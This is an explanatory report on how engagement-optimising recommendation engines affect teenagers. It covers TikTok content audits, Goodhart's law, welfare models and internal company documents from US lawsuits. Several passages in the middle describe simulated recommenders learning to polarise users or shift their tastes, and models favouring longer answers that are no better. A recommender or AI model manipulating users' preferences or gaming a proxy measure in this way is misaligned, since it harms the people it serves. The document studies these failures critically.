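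In the largest recent audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) conclude instead that search was the main route to harmful material. They collected 36,971 videos in France, Italy and Sweden through accounts aged 13, 16, 19 and 40. When the accounts only scrolled, 24% to 28% of the sampled videos on the 13-year-olds' feeds were harmful. When the accounts searched for terms such as "casino" or "restrictive diets", the share across all ages was 35% to 56%. It returned to about its earlier level once they went back to scrolling.

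Saffari and Pierri's findings are consistent with Amnesty International's. Saffari and Pierri's accounts scrolled after half a second to a second, whatever was on the screen, so the engine had almost nothing to learn from. Amnesty International's accounts watched sad videos nearly twice through. The two audits suggest that lingering on a theme changes the feed and that a brief search mostly doesn't, although nobody has compared the two in a single experiment.

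Their percentages aren't comparable either. Saffari and Pierri counted 13 kinds of harm, the most common being sexually suggestive content. They used an AI model to label the videos, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

A search can still bring a child to such material quickly. *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026), by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, describes four British accounts registered with an age of 13 and with TikTok's Restricted Mode switched on. All four were used to search for terms about thinness or depression, then for terms associated with anorexia or self-harm. Posts glorifying both appeared within 10 to 30 minutes of looking through the results, and on one account TikTok suggested searching for a cutting "tutorial".

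Age seems to have a limited effect on TikTok's feed. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) found minimal differences between adult and youth accounts in preliminary results from over 7,000 videos. Saffari and Pierri separated content that TikTok bans for everyone from content that it restricts to adults. In Italy and Sweden, when accounts only scrolled, those set to age 13 got less restricted content than those set to age 40, but no less banned content.

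### What bots cannot show

The programs in these audits run for a set hour, unaffected by tiredness, mood or friends on the app, so the audits can measure what a feed contains but not whether the content made the session longer. Evidence linking content to session time comes from other research, such as the small WatchLens study in the previous section, in which people who got videos from a single category stayed longer. A bot that rewatches every sad video also behaves more consistently than a child would. Saffari and Pierri treat their results as an upper bound on what the engine can serve, not as an estimate of what real users see.

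Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta study. The figures here come from the journalist 段智恆's summary of the story. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then sampled the posts they saw on Instagram over three months. Among the 223 who said that Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts they saw were close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers stressed that this was a correlation and that some of the teenagers might have looked for such posts.

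Young people with eating disorders described a similar pattern in interviews for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*. They said that after watching one video on TikTok, they got so many like it that they found it hard to escape. The researchers named this pattern "View One, See More". These recollections can't show how much was due to the engine and how much to what the young people chose to watch, but they match the results from the bots.

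In a survey by Revealing Reality (2025), 31% of children who spent 30 to 120 minutes a day on TikTok had seen at least one type of high-risk content in the past week. The figure for Instagram was 13%. In a follow-up survey, the Molly Rose Foundation (2026) reported that exposure had fallen slightly for a few of the most serious types, including content that shows self-harm, and had not changed for the rest.

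### How a model can find a tired fifteen-year-old

A ranking model can use these shortcuts without data on age or tiredness, because it can rely on behaviour that correlates with being young and tired. For example, an account that is inactive from 8:30 to 15:30 on weekdays and has been active for 50 minutes at 23:10 probably belongs to a school student who should be asleep.

Suppose that in the afternoon 96% of viewers keep watching after either a comedy clip or a wistful clip about a break-up. Late at night, among accounts with the school-day pattern, 96% still keep watching after the comedy clip, but 98% do after the wistful one. By the formula in the previous section, a run of comedy clips would then last 25 clips on average, and a run of wistful clips 50. A model that rewards continued viewing will recommend more wistful clips only to those accounts at that hour.

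The training data don't explain why sad clips hold viewers longer at night. The clips may comfort people at the end of the day, or perhaps tired viewers find sad material harder to stop watching. The logs show a longer session in either case. The effect on a girl watching in bed is the same as if the model intended to exploit her, though it has no such intention.

Companies' own systems show that users' behaviour reveals their age. Snap estimates users' ages partly from what they do in the app, and YouTube looks for signals that a channel belongs to a child under 13. TikTok has analysed use by predicted age group. It is not public whether TikTok's ranking model receives those predictions, but a model with access to similar behaviour could learn much of the same information without them.

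### Changing the viewer

The shortcuts described so far work by finding tastes the viewer already has. An engine that maximises engagement over weeks could in principle do better by changing those tastes. If people who like one narrow kind of video are easier to please than people with mixed interests, the engine can increase engagement by narrowing people's interests.

Three groups of researchers have shown this in simulations. In the 2020 paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike simulated a site whose model only had to predict what each visitor would click. Visitors' interests drifted with what they saw, and visitors it served well came back more often. They then added an outer loop that ran several copies of the model and repeatedly kept the most successful. Predictions improved, and the audience changed more, both in who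 visited and what they liked. The outer loop resembles the A/B testing in the previous section, where staff keep whichever version does best without knowing why.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested a political content recommender on simulated users. The recommender used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users then clicked more reliably on matching content.

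In a 2022 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues also found that an engine trained for long-term engagement moved simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. To counter this, they trained a second model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would shift under a new engine, and penalised the engine for shifts outside a range they had defined as safe. The penalised engine avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

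In each case the researchers decided how the simulated people would respond to what they saw. The results show that an engine will use such a shortcut if one exists, but not how easily a real fifteen-year-old's tastes change, or whether an engine could learn to change them from noisy logs.

There is no clear public demonstration that a deployed engine has raised session time by changing users' tastes. It would be hard to detect, because a feed also changes when the engine learns more about tastes a person already had, which is how Luo and colleagues explain the shift in feeds after the bedtime videos. The closest example in the court documents is a plan made by people. In 2019, under the goal to "increase habitual users", YouTube's strategy was to find interests that drive frequent use and introduce more viewers to them. Introducing someone to a new hobby may do them good, and the plan doesn't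 show what happened to anyone's tastes.

### Did the engine learn it?

Lawsuits have revealed a good deal about autoplay, notifications and screen-time tools, because people designed those features and discussed them in writing. But Chapman and Steinberg found that the released documents had not yet yielded significant insights into TikTok's ranking. Training a model produces no written explanation of why it shows sad videos late at night. Evidence would have to come from experiments on the model, and only the company can run most of those.

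YouTube's vice-president of engineering told a Los Angeles jury on 24 February 2026 that the recommendation algorithm doesn't encourage endless scrolling (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed*). The witness had built the system, but was testifying for a defendant. In an internal document, however, a senior YouTube engineer wrote that maximising watch time had meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had when coming to YouTube". YouTube has measured satisfaction as well as engagement since 2016, so both descriptions could be accurate for different periods.

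The testimony also concerns the system's purpose, which doesn't settle what the system has learned. The best evidence on that is still the SlateQ experiment at YouTube, where a change in ranking lengthened engagement without any new feature. But Ie and colleagues didn't report which videos or viewers accounted for the gain, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the system had found better videos or people who struggle to stop watching.

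In March 2026, a jury found YouTube and Meta negligent in the design of their platforms. It did not have to decide how much of the harm came from features and how much from ranking, and the two are especially hard to separate when a feed narrows to one topic. TikTok's engine may have followed one sad video with another without anyone at the company programming it to. People still chose watch time as a signal, and they decide whether to correct the result. TikTok says it spreads out videos about mental health within a feed, but Amnesty International saw no sign of this on its test accounts.

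## Why can more time mean less benefit?

People tend to stay with what they enjoy, so among ordinary sessions, longer ones may well be better. A company that sees this in its data could conclude that lengthening sessions will make people better off. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that conclusion, but it doesn't explain where the reasoning fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can weaken the link between session time and benefit, which here means whatever a session adds to user welfare.

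### Noise shrinks the gain

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a session's length, U, is the sum of its benefit, V, and noise, N, which covers everything else that affects how long people stay, such as a late bus. All three are differences from the average, in the same units. V and N are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. A very long session probably has a high V, but it probably has a high N too. The benefit to expect from a session of length u is

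E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the slope of a regression line, which is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because the noise is independent of the benefit, the covariance is just var(V), and the variance of U is the sum of the two variances.

If benefit and noise have equal variance, a session 4 units longer than average predicts only 2 extra units of benefit. If the noise has three times the variance of the benefit, the same session predicts 1. This kind of noise shrinks the predicted gain but never makes it negative, so some other mechanism must explain any harm from longer sessions.

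*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it accordingly. In a feed, the discount would change the ranking only if some videos' times were noisier than others'. Two clips that each add 4 units of session time would tie without the discount, but with it the expected benefit might be 2 units for one clip and 1 for the noisier one.

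Normal distributions also make extreme errors very rare, but session data may contain many of them. Suppose one session in a hundred runs for five hours because the viewer has fallen asleep with autoplay on, and this happens as often in good sessions as in bad ones. The longest 1% of sessions are then all ones where the viewer fell asleep, and their average benefit is the same as that of other sessions, so selecting for the very longest sessions would not increase the average benefit.

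*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The paper is about training language models on imperfect rewards, but one of its models just keeps the outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the benefit and heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than the benefit's, the expected benefit of the kept outcomes falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and benefit has no upper limit, the expected benefit keeps growing instead.

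*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how average benefit changes as an imperfect measure is used to select options more strictly. In one case, benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measure's error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Stricter selection first raises average benefit, then lowers it back towards the starting level. By the paper's rule of thumb, a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal can safely pick out only about the top half of the options, and safely picking out the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. An engine that shows ten posts out of 1,500 candidates is picking the top 0.7%. Whether the rule applies to a feed depends on how the errors in its time predictions are distributed, which outsiders can't check.

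If the error in session length as a measure of benefit is independent of the benefit itself, selecting for long sessions will at worst give people average benefit. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the errors are most extreme where benefit is lowest, expected benefit can fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of benefit. Late-night viewing might fit this pattern, if the sessions whose length most overstates their benefit are those of tired people who would be better off asleep.

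### Past the range of the data

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone observed its link with the goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit of a session of t minutes is

benefit = 10 · ln(1 + t/10) − 0.2t

The first term rises quickly and then flattens, because the best videos and messages tend to come first. The second term subtracts 0.2 for every minute the session takes from something else.

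| Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.9 |
| 20 minutes | 7.0 |
| 40 minutes | 8.1 |
| 70 minutes | 6.8 |
| 120 minutes | 1.6 |
| 150 minutes | −2.3 |

Net benefit peaks at 40 minutes, when another minute of viewing adds 0.2 and takes away 0.2. It falls to zero at about 133 minutes.

A company with data only on sessions of 10 to 30 minutes would see benefit rise with time. A straight line through the values at 10 and 30 minutes predicts a benefit of about 21 for a two-hour session, but the true figure is 1.6.

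Even with data on long sessions, averages can hide the problem. Suppose nine people have 20-minute sessions and one has a 120-minute session, and an improved engine makes every session 10% longer. The nine each gain about 0.25 units of benefit, and the tenth person loses 1.5. Average benefit rises, so a company that looked only at the average would probably launch the change, even if it could measure benefit directly.

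Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In the example, the company fits too simple a model to a relationship that is the same throughout. In the other version, the relationship itself changes at some point, which for a teenager could be bedtime. An extra minute of use might replace a minute of television before bedtime and a minute of sleep after it. A curve fitted to her afternoon use would then give wrong predictions for the night, even if it fit the afternoon data perfectly.

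### Time without its cause

Causal Goodhart can occur even when a company has complete data. Suppose good conversations with friends keep a teenager on an app longer and also benefit her. Time and benefit are then correlated because they share a cause. If the company makes these conversations easier to start, both will rise. But if it adds autoplay, only her time on the app will rise, and her benefit will fall because she has less time for other things.

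Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of intervention metric manipulation, because it sets the measure directly and changes nothing else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but a system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no better.

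The Netflix experiment in the previous section comes close to isolating the effect of autoplay on session length. Sessions got shorter without autoplay, although Netflix offered both groups the same programmes. The lost minutes had depended on the autoplay countdown, so they are weak evidence of how good the programmes were.

### Uploaders adapt to the measure

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, such as a video uploader. If an engine rewards watch time, an uploader can put the answer to a question at the end of a ten-minute video instead of the beginning. The viewer then spends ten minutes on something she could have learned in one. The uploader only wants an audience and needn't mean any harm. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

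*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of adaptation with written documents and an AI model as the ranker. Over 20 rounds, a second model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to share features with the top-ranked ones, while a third judged quality. In all six subject areas, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the top-ranked ones and its quality fell, by 0.068 on average. In three of those areas, a control rewrote documents toward random features instead, and the correlation fell much less or not at all.

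The documents didn't generally get worse; their average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in one. A platform could therefore maintain the quality of its material while its ranking signal gradually became a less accurate measure of that quality. Video may differ, because padding takes up the viewer's time even if the information is just as good.

### Leaving sleep out of the objective

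These mechanisms show how harm can happen, but they don't make it inevitable. A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closer to showing that it is. In the model, a person values several goods that compete for limited resources, and more of any one good always makes the person better off. A machine has an objective that counts only some of these goods. It changes the world step by step to raise its score on that objective, until it approaches the highest score it can reach.

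Suppose a recommendation engine's objective counts viewing and omits sleep. The theorem's main condition is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each good matters less and less, relative to the resources it takes, the more of it a person has. Under this condition, for any level of welfare, however low, the engine will eventually bring welfare down to that level or below if sleep can fall far enough. This is true however the engine optimises and whichever incomplete set of goods it counts.

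Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system and four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A smaller example with viewing and sleep shows the same pattern. Suppose a girl's welfare is the sum of her viewing and sleep, in arbitrary units, and the squares of the two can add up to at most 100. She starts with 2 units of viewing and 9 of sleep, so her welfare is 11. As the engine adds viewing, her welfare could rise to 14.1, with about 7.1 units of each. But an engine that counts only viewing will keep adding it until she has 10 units of viewing and no sleep. Her welfare is then 10, which is lower than when she started.

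No app reaches that end point. A teenager eventually falls asleep, and a parent may take her phone away long before that. She can't sleep less than zero hours, so her loss has a limit too. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether today's feeds have passed the point where more viewing does harm. It does imply that improving the optimiser won't fix an incomplete objective, because a better optimiser gets closer to the end point.

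Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the machine can raise its score without changing the omitted goods, a suitable objective tracks welfare exactly. A feed would roughly meet this condition if its extra viewing replaced only time a teenager would otherwise have wasted, and never sleep.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. "Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that an objective built from the goods a person currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require, improves welfare over small enough steps, provided the machine doesn't waste resources. Watch time could therefore have been the right replacement for clicks when YouTube switched in 2012, and still have needed replacing once viewing had grown.

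### Two selves, one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan offer an explanation for why a person would keep watching even when it makes her worse off. They model a user as an impulsive self and a reflective self that share one feed. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to stay only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there. The model treats the reflective self's interests as the user's real ones.

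Let q be the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still gets something out of the feed, and let h be the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The earlier session formula combined these into a single chance of continuing. While the reflective self's interest lasts, each item is worth v and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere.

A session then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net gain of v − W. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. It adds h/(1 − h) items on average, each with a loss of W. Adding the phases together gives

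expected items = 1/(1 − q) + h/(1 − h)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · h/(1 − h)

The first line adds h/(1 − h) and the second subtracts it, so anything that raises h alone makes the session longer and the user worse off. If her expected welfare drops below zero, she stops opening the app. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| q | h | Expected items | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
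| 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

A company that logs only session length can hardly tell a 19-item session from a 20-item one, but the user gets a benefit of 11 from a feed that is hard to leave and 40 from a feed that holds her interest for longer. If the company kept raising h, which measures how hard the feed is to leave, sessions would grow until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only h varies, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. This might help explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

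The company in the model tries to maximise user welfare but mistakenly treats session length as evidence of it, so removing the advertising would not correct the problem.

A higher h isn't always bad, because funny clips may be both harder to leave and more enjoyable. If each item's value were 3 + h instead of 3, welfare would rise from 20 to a peak of 24.7 at an h of about 0.68 before falling. Time can also mislead when no one is hooked, because a session can grow when each item delivers less, as when a series of tutorials replaces one short video that would have been enough.

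In the model, autoplay raises h. A reminder to take a break lets the reflective self decide whether to continue, so it should have little effect on someone who still wants to watch and a large effect on someone who is watching only because they are hooked. A page of thumbnails offers the reflective self better choices but also gives the impulsive self more things to react to.

Several of the assumptions fit teenagers poorly. The model treats users as unchanging, so it can't account for habits, and it assumes that the reflective self can predict how sessions usually go. It also takes the value of the alternative as given, but if a girl's friends are all on the app, her time away from it is worth less to her. Halving that value (W) from 1 to 0.5 raises the average number of unwanted items she will tolerate before giving up on the app from 20 to 50.

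### Temptation and the alternative

In the two-selves model, temptation affects how long users stay, whereas in *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024), it affects what they choose. Each item has an enrichment score for each user, which is its actual benefit to them, and a temptation score, which is its pull at the moment of choice. Users choose by a weighted average of the two scores. They rate items afterwards by a similar average, which is assumed to give more weight to enrichment. Their options always include something outside the platform.

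Suppose a girl gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 when she chooses and 0.8 when she rates. The scores are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Prank clip | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| A rival app | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Sleep | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

If the platform offers a teenager both a prank clip and a documentary, she picks the prank clip, although she would rate the documentary higher. But recommending only the documentary doesn't always help her. At 16:30, when her alternative is a rival app, she would ignore the documentary and leave. The prank clip would keep her on the platform, and she would be slightly better off watching it than using the rival app.

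At 23:00 she would choose either video over sleep, but either one, even the documentary, would leave her worse off than sleeping. The best the platform can do at that hour is recommend nothing, or something too dull to keep her up. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about a student putting off revision for an important exam.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, at each step, whatever adds the most expected enrichment given the user's likely alternatives. The proof assumes that the platform knows both scores for every item and how likely each alternative is. A real platform would have to estimate these. Alternatives are particularly hard to observe, although the time of day and a school-day pattern of use give some indication. Anwar and colleagues also think their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than social media feeds, where people have practically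 consumed a post by the time they see it.

### Do people watch more than they want to?

Both models assume a conflict between what people do in the moment and what they want on reflection. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested for this conflict in a randomised experiment, which took place in 2020 and covered six major platforms, including Facebook. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's later policy brief (2026) describes the sample as roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64.

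The experiment tested two interventions. One temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming and that cutting down for a while makes it easier to go on using less. The other intervention let people set limits on their own future screen time, and these limits substantially reduced use. This suggests that people's preferences about their use conflicted, because someone without such a conflict could stop when she wanted to and wouldn't need a limit.

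Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, meaning that these adults would use it 31% less without such problems. The figure isn't the share of people who are addicted, and it depends on the economic model as well as the data.

The experiment supports the idea of two selves, but it undermines the model's reassuring prediction that a company can't lengthen sessions for ever because the reflective self will foresee the harm and stay away. Allcott and colleagues found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to habit formation. Suppose the girl in the first table of selves believes that h is 0.90 when it is really 0.97. She expects a welfare of 11 and opens the app, but on average she gets −12.3, and she might go on doing this for a long time.

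El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a company that makes a similar mistake about its users. In the simulation, the user's declared taste drifts towards whatever the feed has already shown. They scored 100,000 settings of a simple recommender by a measure that assumed the user's taste was ten times more firmly anchored than it was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the setting that did best on the measure achieved less than 2% of the best possible score on the goal. They offer this as an illustration of what feedback can do, and don't claim that real feeds behave this way.

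No one under 18 took part in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The share of use due to self-control problems could be higher among adolescents, whose ability to stop is still developing. It could also be lower if parents already restrict their use or if they spend more of it keeping up with friends. At the adult rate, self-control problems would account for about 28 of the 15-year-old's 90 minutes a day, but there is no good reason to expect her to match the average adult. The conflict is probably stronger among adolescents, although the evidence for it is better for adults.

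### But she chose to watch

Many economists would doubt this. The girl chose to keep watching when she could have done something else, and what people give up for a thing is usually better evidence of its value than what they say about it. People also overstate how much they want to watch things that are good for them. A researcher who helped develop the temptation model chose *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. An engine that followed stated preferences could fill a feed with films that users say they want but don't watch.

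This is a good reason to be wary of anyone who claims to know what people really want, but a weaker reason to trust session time, because people's choices conflict. A person who sets a 30-minute limit in the afternoon and overrides it at night has revealed two preferences. A company that counts only the second has decided which matters, even if it considers itself neutral. The adults who used Allcott and colleagues' limits showed by their behaviour, not just in a survey, that they wanted to use social media less.

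Anwar and colleagues cite older evidence of the same kind from a study by Milkman and colleagues of Quickflix, a DVD rental service. The study compared the order in which customers rented films with the order in which they returned them. The films customers put on their lists weren't always the ones they most wanted to watch once they had them at home.

Time on an app is also a poor measure of how much better off a person is. It shows at most that, when choosing, she preferred the next video to what she could have done instead. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* makes a related point about outings, which can match someone's tastes and still not be worth the journey. In its simulations, an ordinary recommender left people better off on average than no recommender, but it did harm in about 38% of cases. Average gains from personalisation, like those in the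 Wayfair experiment, therefore don't rule out losses for a large minority.

### When longer sessions do mean more benefit

Session time can still be a sound proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it leaves users only slightly worse off if no item is very hard to leave and all items are worth roughly the same. They compare the platform to a party host who refills any bowl guests empty. Refilling works well for salad, but guests who have just finished the crisps might prefer the host to take the bowl away.

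The girl's 20 minutes at 16:30 are fairly close to the favourable case, but her 70 minutes in bed are not. A company using session time as a proxy for benefit would do better to rely on it in the afternoon than at night.

A company could also check which kind of feed it has by asking people after a session whether it was worth their time and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In the two-selves model, among long enough sessions, the longer ones are better for the user if interest tends to outlast the hook (q is greater than h) and worse if the hook tends to outlast interest. The company could make this comparison even if few people answered, because it needs the answers only to judge the feed as a whole, not to rank each video.

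One way to check whether longer sessions reflect a better feed is to count how many people open the app. If a change lengthens sessions while fewer people come back, it has probably made the feed harder to leave without making it better. This check works only for people who are free to stay away. A teenager whose friends arrange everything on the app may keep opening it however bad the feed gets.

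## What did the companies aim for and know about teenagers' time?

The companies already collect much of the data needed for such checks. They log how long each person stays, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all studied whether people stay longer than they want to. They have published little of this. Outsiders know about it mainly because families, school districts and states sued the companies in the United States, where courts can make each side hand over internal documents.

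Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes hundreds of these documents, usually a phrase or a sentence at a time, to argue that the companies knew they were doing harm. Lawyers for school districts filed the brief against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube on 21 November 2025. Chapman and Steinberg write from a university institute, but they often rely on the same brief or on experts whom the plaintiffs hired. When their figures match the brief's, both often come from the same document.

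### Time targets at Meta

Meta had explicit targets for time spent until about 2017. At a trial in Los Angeles on 18 February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a goal of raising time spent by 12% in 2016. Reports differ on whose time he meant. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a goal for users in general, while Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial* describes one for teenagers. Only the email itself could settle this, so the 12% goal is weak evidence that Meta had a target for teenagers in particular.

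The evidence of such a target is better for the following year. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports on a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal. The brief also quotes a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, in a passage where Zuckerberg is only "suggesting" it as the top goal for 2017. Either way, executives wanted to increase the time teenagers spent on Instagram.

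Lanier also showed documents with goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), Zuckerberg replied that he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

Zuckerberg had once told Congress that Instagram employees had no goals to increase the time people spent there. Confronted in court with documents that seemed to contradict this, he said the company had previously had such goals (Fortune, 2026). In a deposition played at a separate trial in New Mexico, which Fortune (2026) covered in March, he said time spent had been one of the major engagement goals, but that the company had focused on other metrics from some point in 2017. The emails are compatible with that date.

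The parties disagree about what came afterwards. A 2022 document listed "milestones" for Instagram in which average daily use would rise 15%, from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. KQ2, a local broadcaster, reports that Zuckerberg denied these were goals and said the company expected to see them if it did good work. The distinction holds if no launch or bonus depended on reaching the figure. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that teams received bonuses for significantly boosting engagement, including time on the platform, but the brief doesn't date those bonuses.

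A company can stop setting company-wide targets for time spent while its ranking models go on predicting viewing time. In undated messages quoted by Lieff Cabraser, one Meta employee wrote that the core algorithm optimised for impressions and sessions, for teenagers as for everyone else. Another objected that ranking relied mainly on predicted viewing time and engagement, even though teenagers are impulsive. In 2024 an employee imagined how the public would react to learning that Meta ranked children's Facebook feeds by what made them consume the most. Larry Birnbaum, an algorithm expert whom Meta hired and later withdrew, did not dispute that its ranking systems have engagement objectives. Zuckerberg's answer and these messages can therefore all be accurate.

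Maximising sessions is not quite the same as maximising time, either, since notifications can add many short visits.

### Aims at the other companies

In "Thoughts on YouTube Discovery", an undated document, a YouTube engineer wrote that maximising watch time meant ignoring what users had come for. Chapman and Steinberg, who cite it, also cite a 2017 presentation that set out a plan for YouTube Kids, an app for children under 13, to become a daily tool for all children of that age worldwide. In a 2018 review of outside research, they report, YouTube's own researchers described how recommendations could contribute to an "addiction cycle".

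TikTok's staff described minors as the app's core audience, and the company's main goals were retention and time spent. Snap relied partly on Streaks, which count the consecutive days on which two people have sent each other pictures and reset to zero if either misses a day. Snap's 2018 research described Streaks as a main driver of engagement among minors, who took them very seriously because of social pressure. An internal engineering document described the end result as "a compulsive behavioral pattern". Streaks don't involve a recommendation engine, so some of the time teenagers spend on Snapchat doesn't depend on how it ranks content.

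### How long teenagers stayed

Chapman and Steinberg's two reports include these figures from internal documents.

| Service and group | Time on the service | Document |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, users thought to be under 15 | 1.74 hours a day on average (104 minutes) | Data analysis, undated |
| TikTok, users thought to be 18 to 24 | 1.24 hours a day on average (74 minutes) | The same analysis |
| TikTok, users aged 13 to 17 | More than 4 hours a day for the top tenth | Table of use by age, undated |
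| YouTube, US teenagers | 88 minutes a day on average | Strategy meeting paper, 2019 |
| Instagram, US teenagers | More than 28 hours a week for 407,000 people | Usage study, undated |

TikTok's youngest users spent 40% more time on the app than young adults did. That fits the idea that younger people find it harder to stop, but a 14-year-old may also have more free time than someone with a job.

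Another internal presentation equates 1.5 million people with 11.7% of Instagram's American teenage users, which implies a total of about 13 million. On that basis, the Instagram figure means that roughly 3% of them averaged more than four hours a day. A message in the plaintiffs' brief gives a number above 550,000, which would be just over 4%. If the documents date from similar years, TikTok's share was more than twice as high.

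The counts of heavy TikTok users are less reliable than the percentages. One of the plaintiffs' experts cites documents in which about 13% of American minors on TikTok, or nearly 9 million, used it for more than 3.5 hours a day. Another expert cites 10 million who used it for more than six hours, a level that TikTok labelled "objective harmful usage" and placed at the 99th percentile. The two counts can't describe the same group, since anyone above six hours is also above 3.5. If 9 million people are 13% of the group, the top 1% is about 700,000 people. The 10 million may include adults or users in other countries.

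Even the 9 million figure looks too high. At 13%, it implies 69 million minors on TikTok in the United States, where the 2020 census counted about 73 million people under 18, including babies. The 13% may still be right, because it fits well with the top tenth spending more than four hours.

Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, testified that about 20% of the app's roughly 450 million daily users were teenagers. Company statistics reportedly show that users aged 13 to 17 account for nearly half of all time spent on the app. If both figures describe the same population, the average teenager spent about four times as long on the app as the average older user.

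### What users told the researchers

Meta's researchers studied "problematic use", which is not a clinical diagnosis. Under one internal definition, a person had to report a lack of control or feelings of guilt about using Facebook, and also harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. They had to report experiencing both very often or all the time.

Estimates of problematic use depended heavily on the survey questions. In a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users, researchers classed 3.1% as having severe problematic use and 55% as having a mild form. Meta published the 3.1% and called it an upper bound. In 2019 the researchers rewrote the questions to follow the format of mental health scales, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and got a figure of 12.5%. The second result makes "upper bound" hard to defend, though it can't show that the problem grew fourfold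 in a year, because the questions and countries were different. Internal estimates by age, which Chapman and Steinberg reproduce from an expert's report, were highest for teenagers and young adults and lower for older users.

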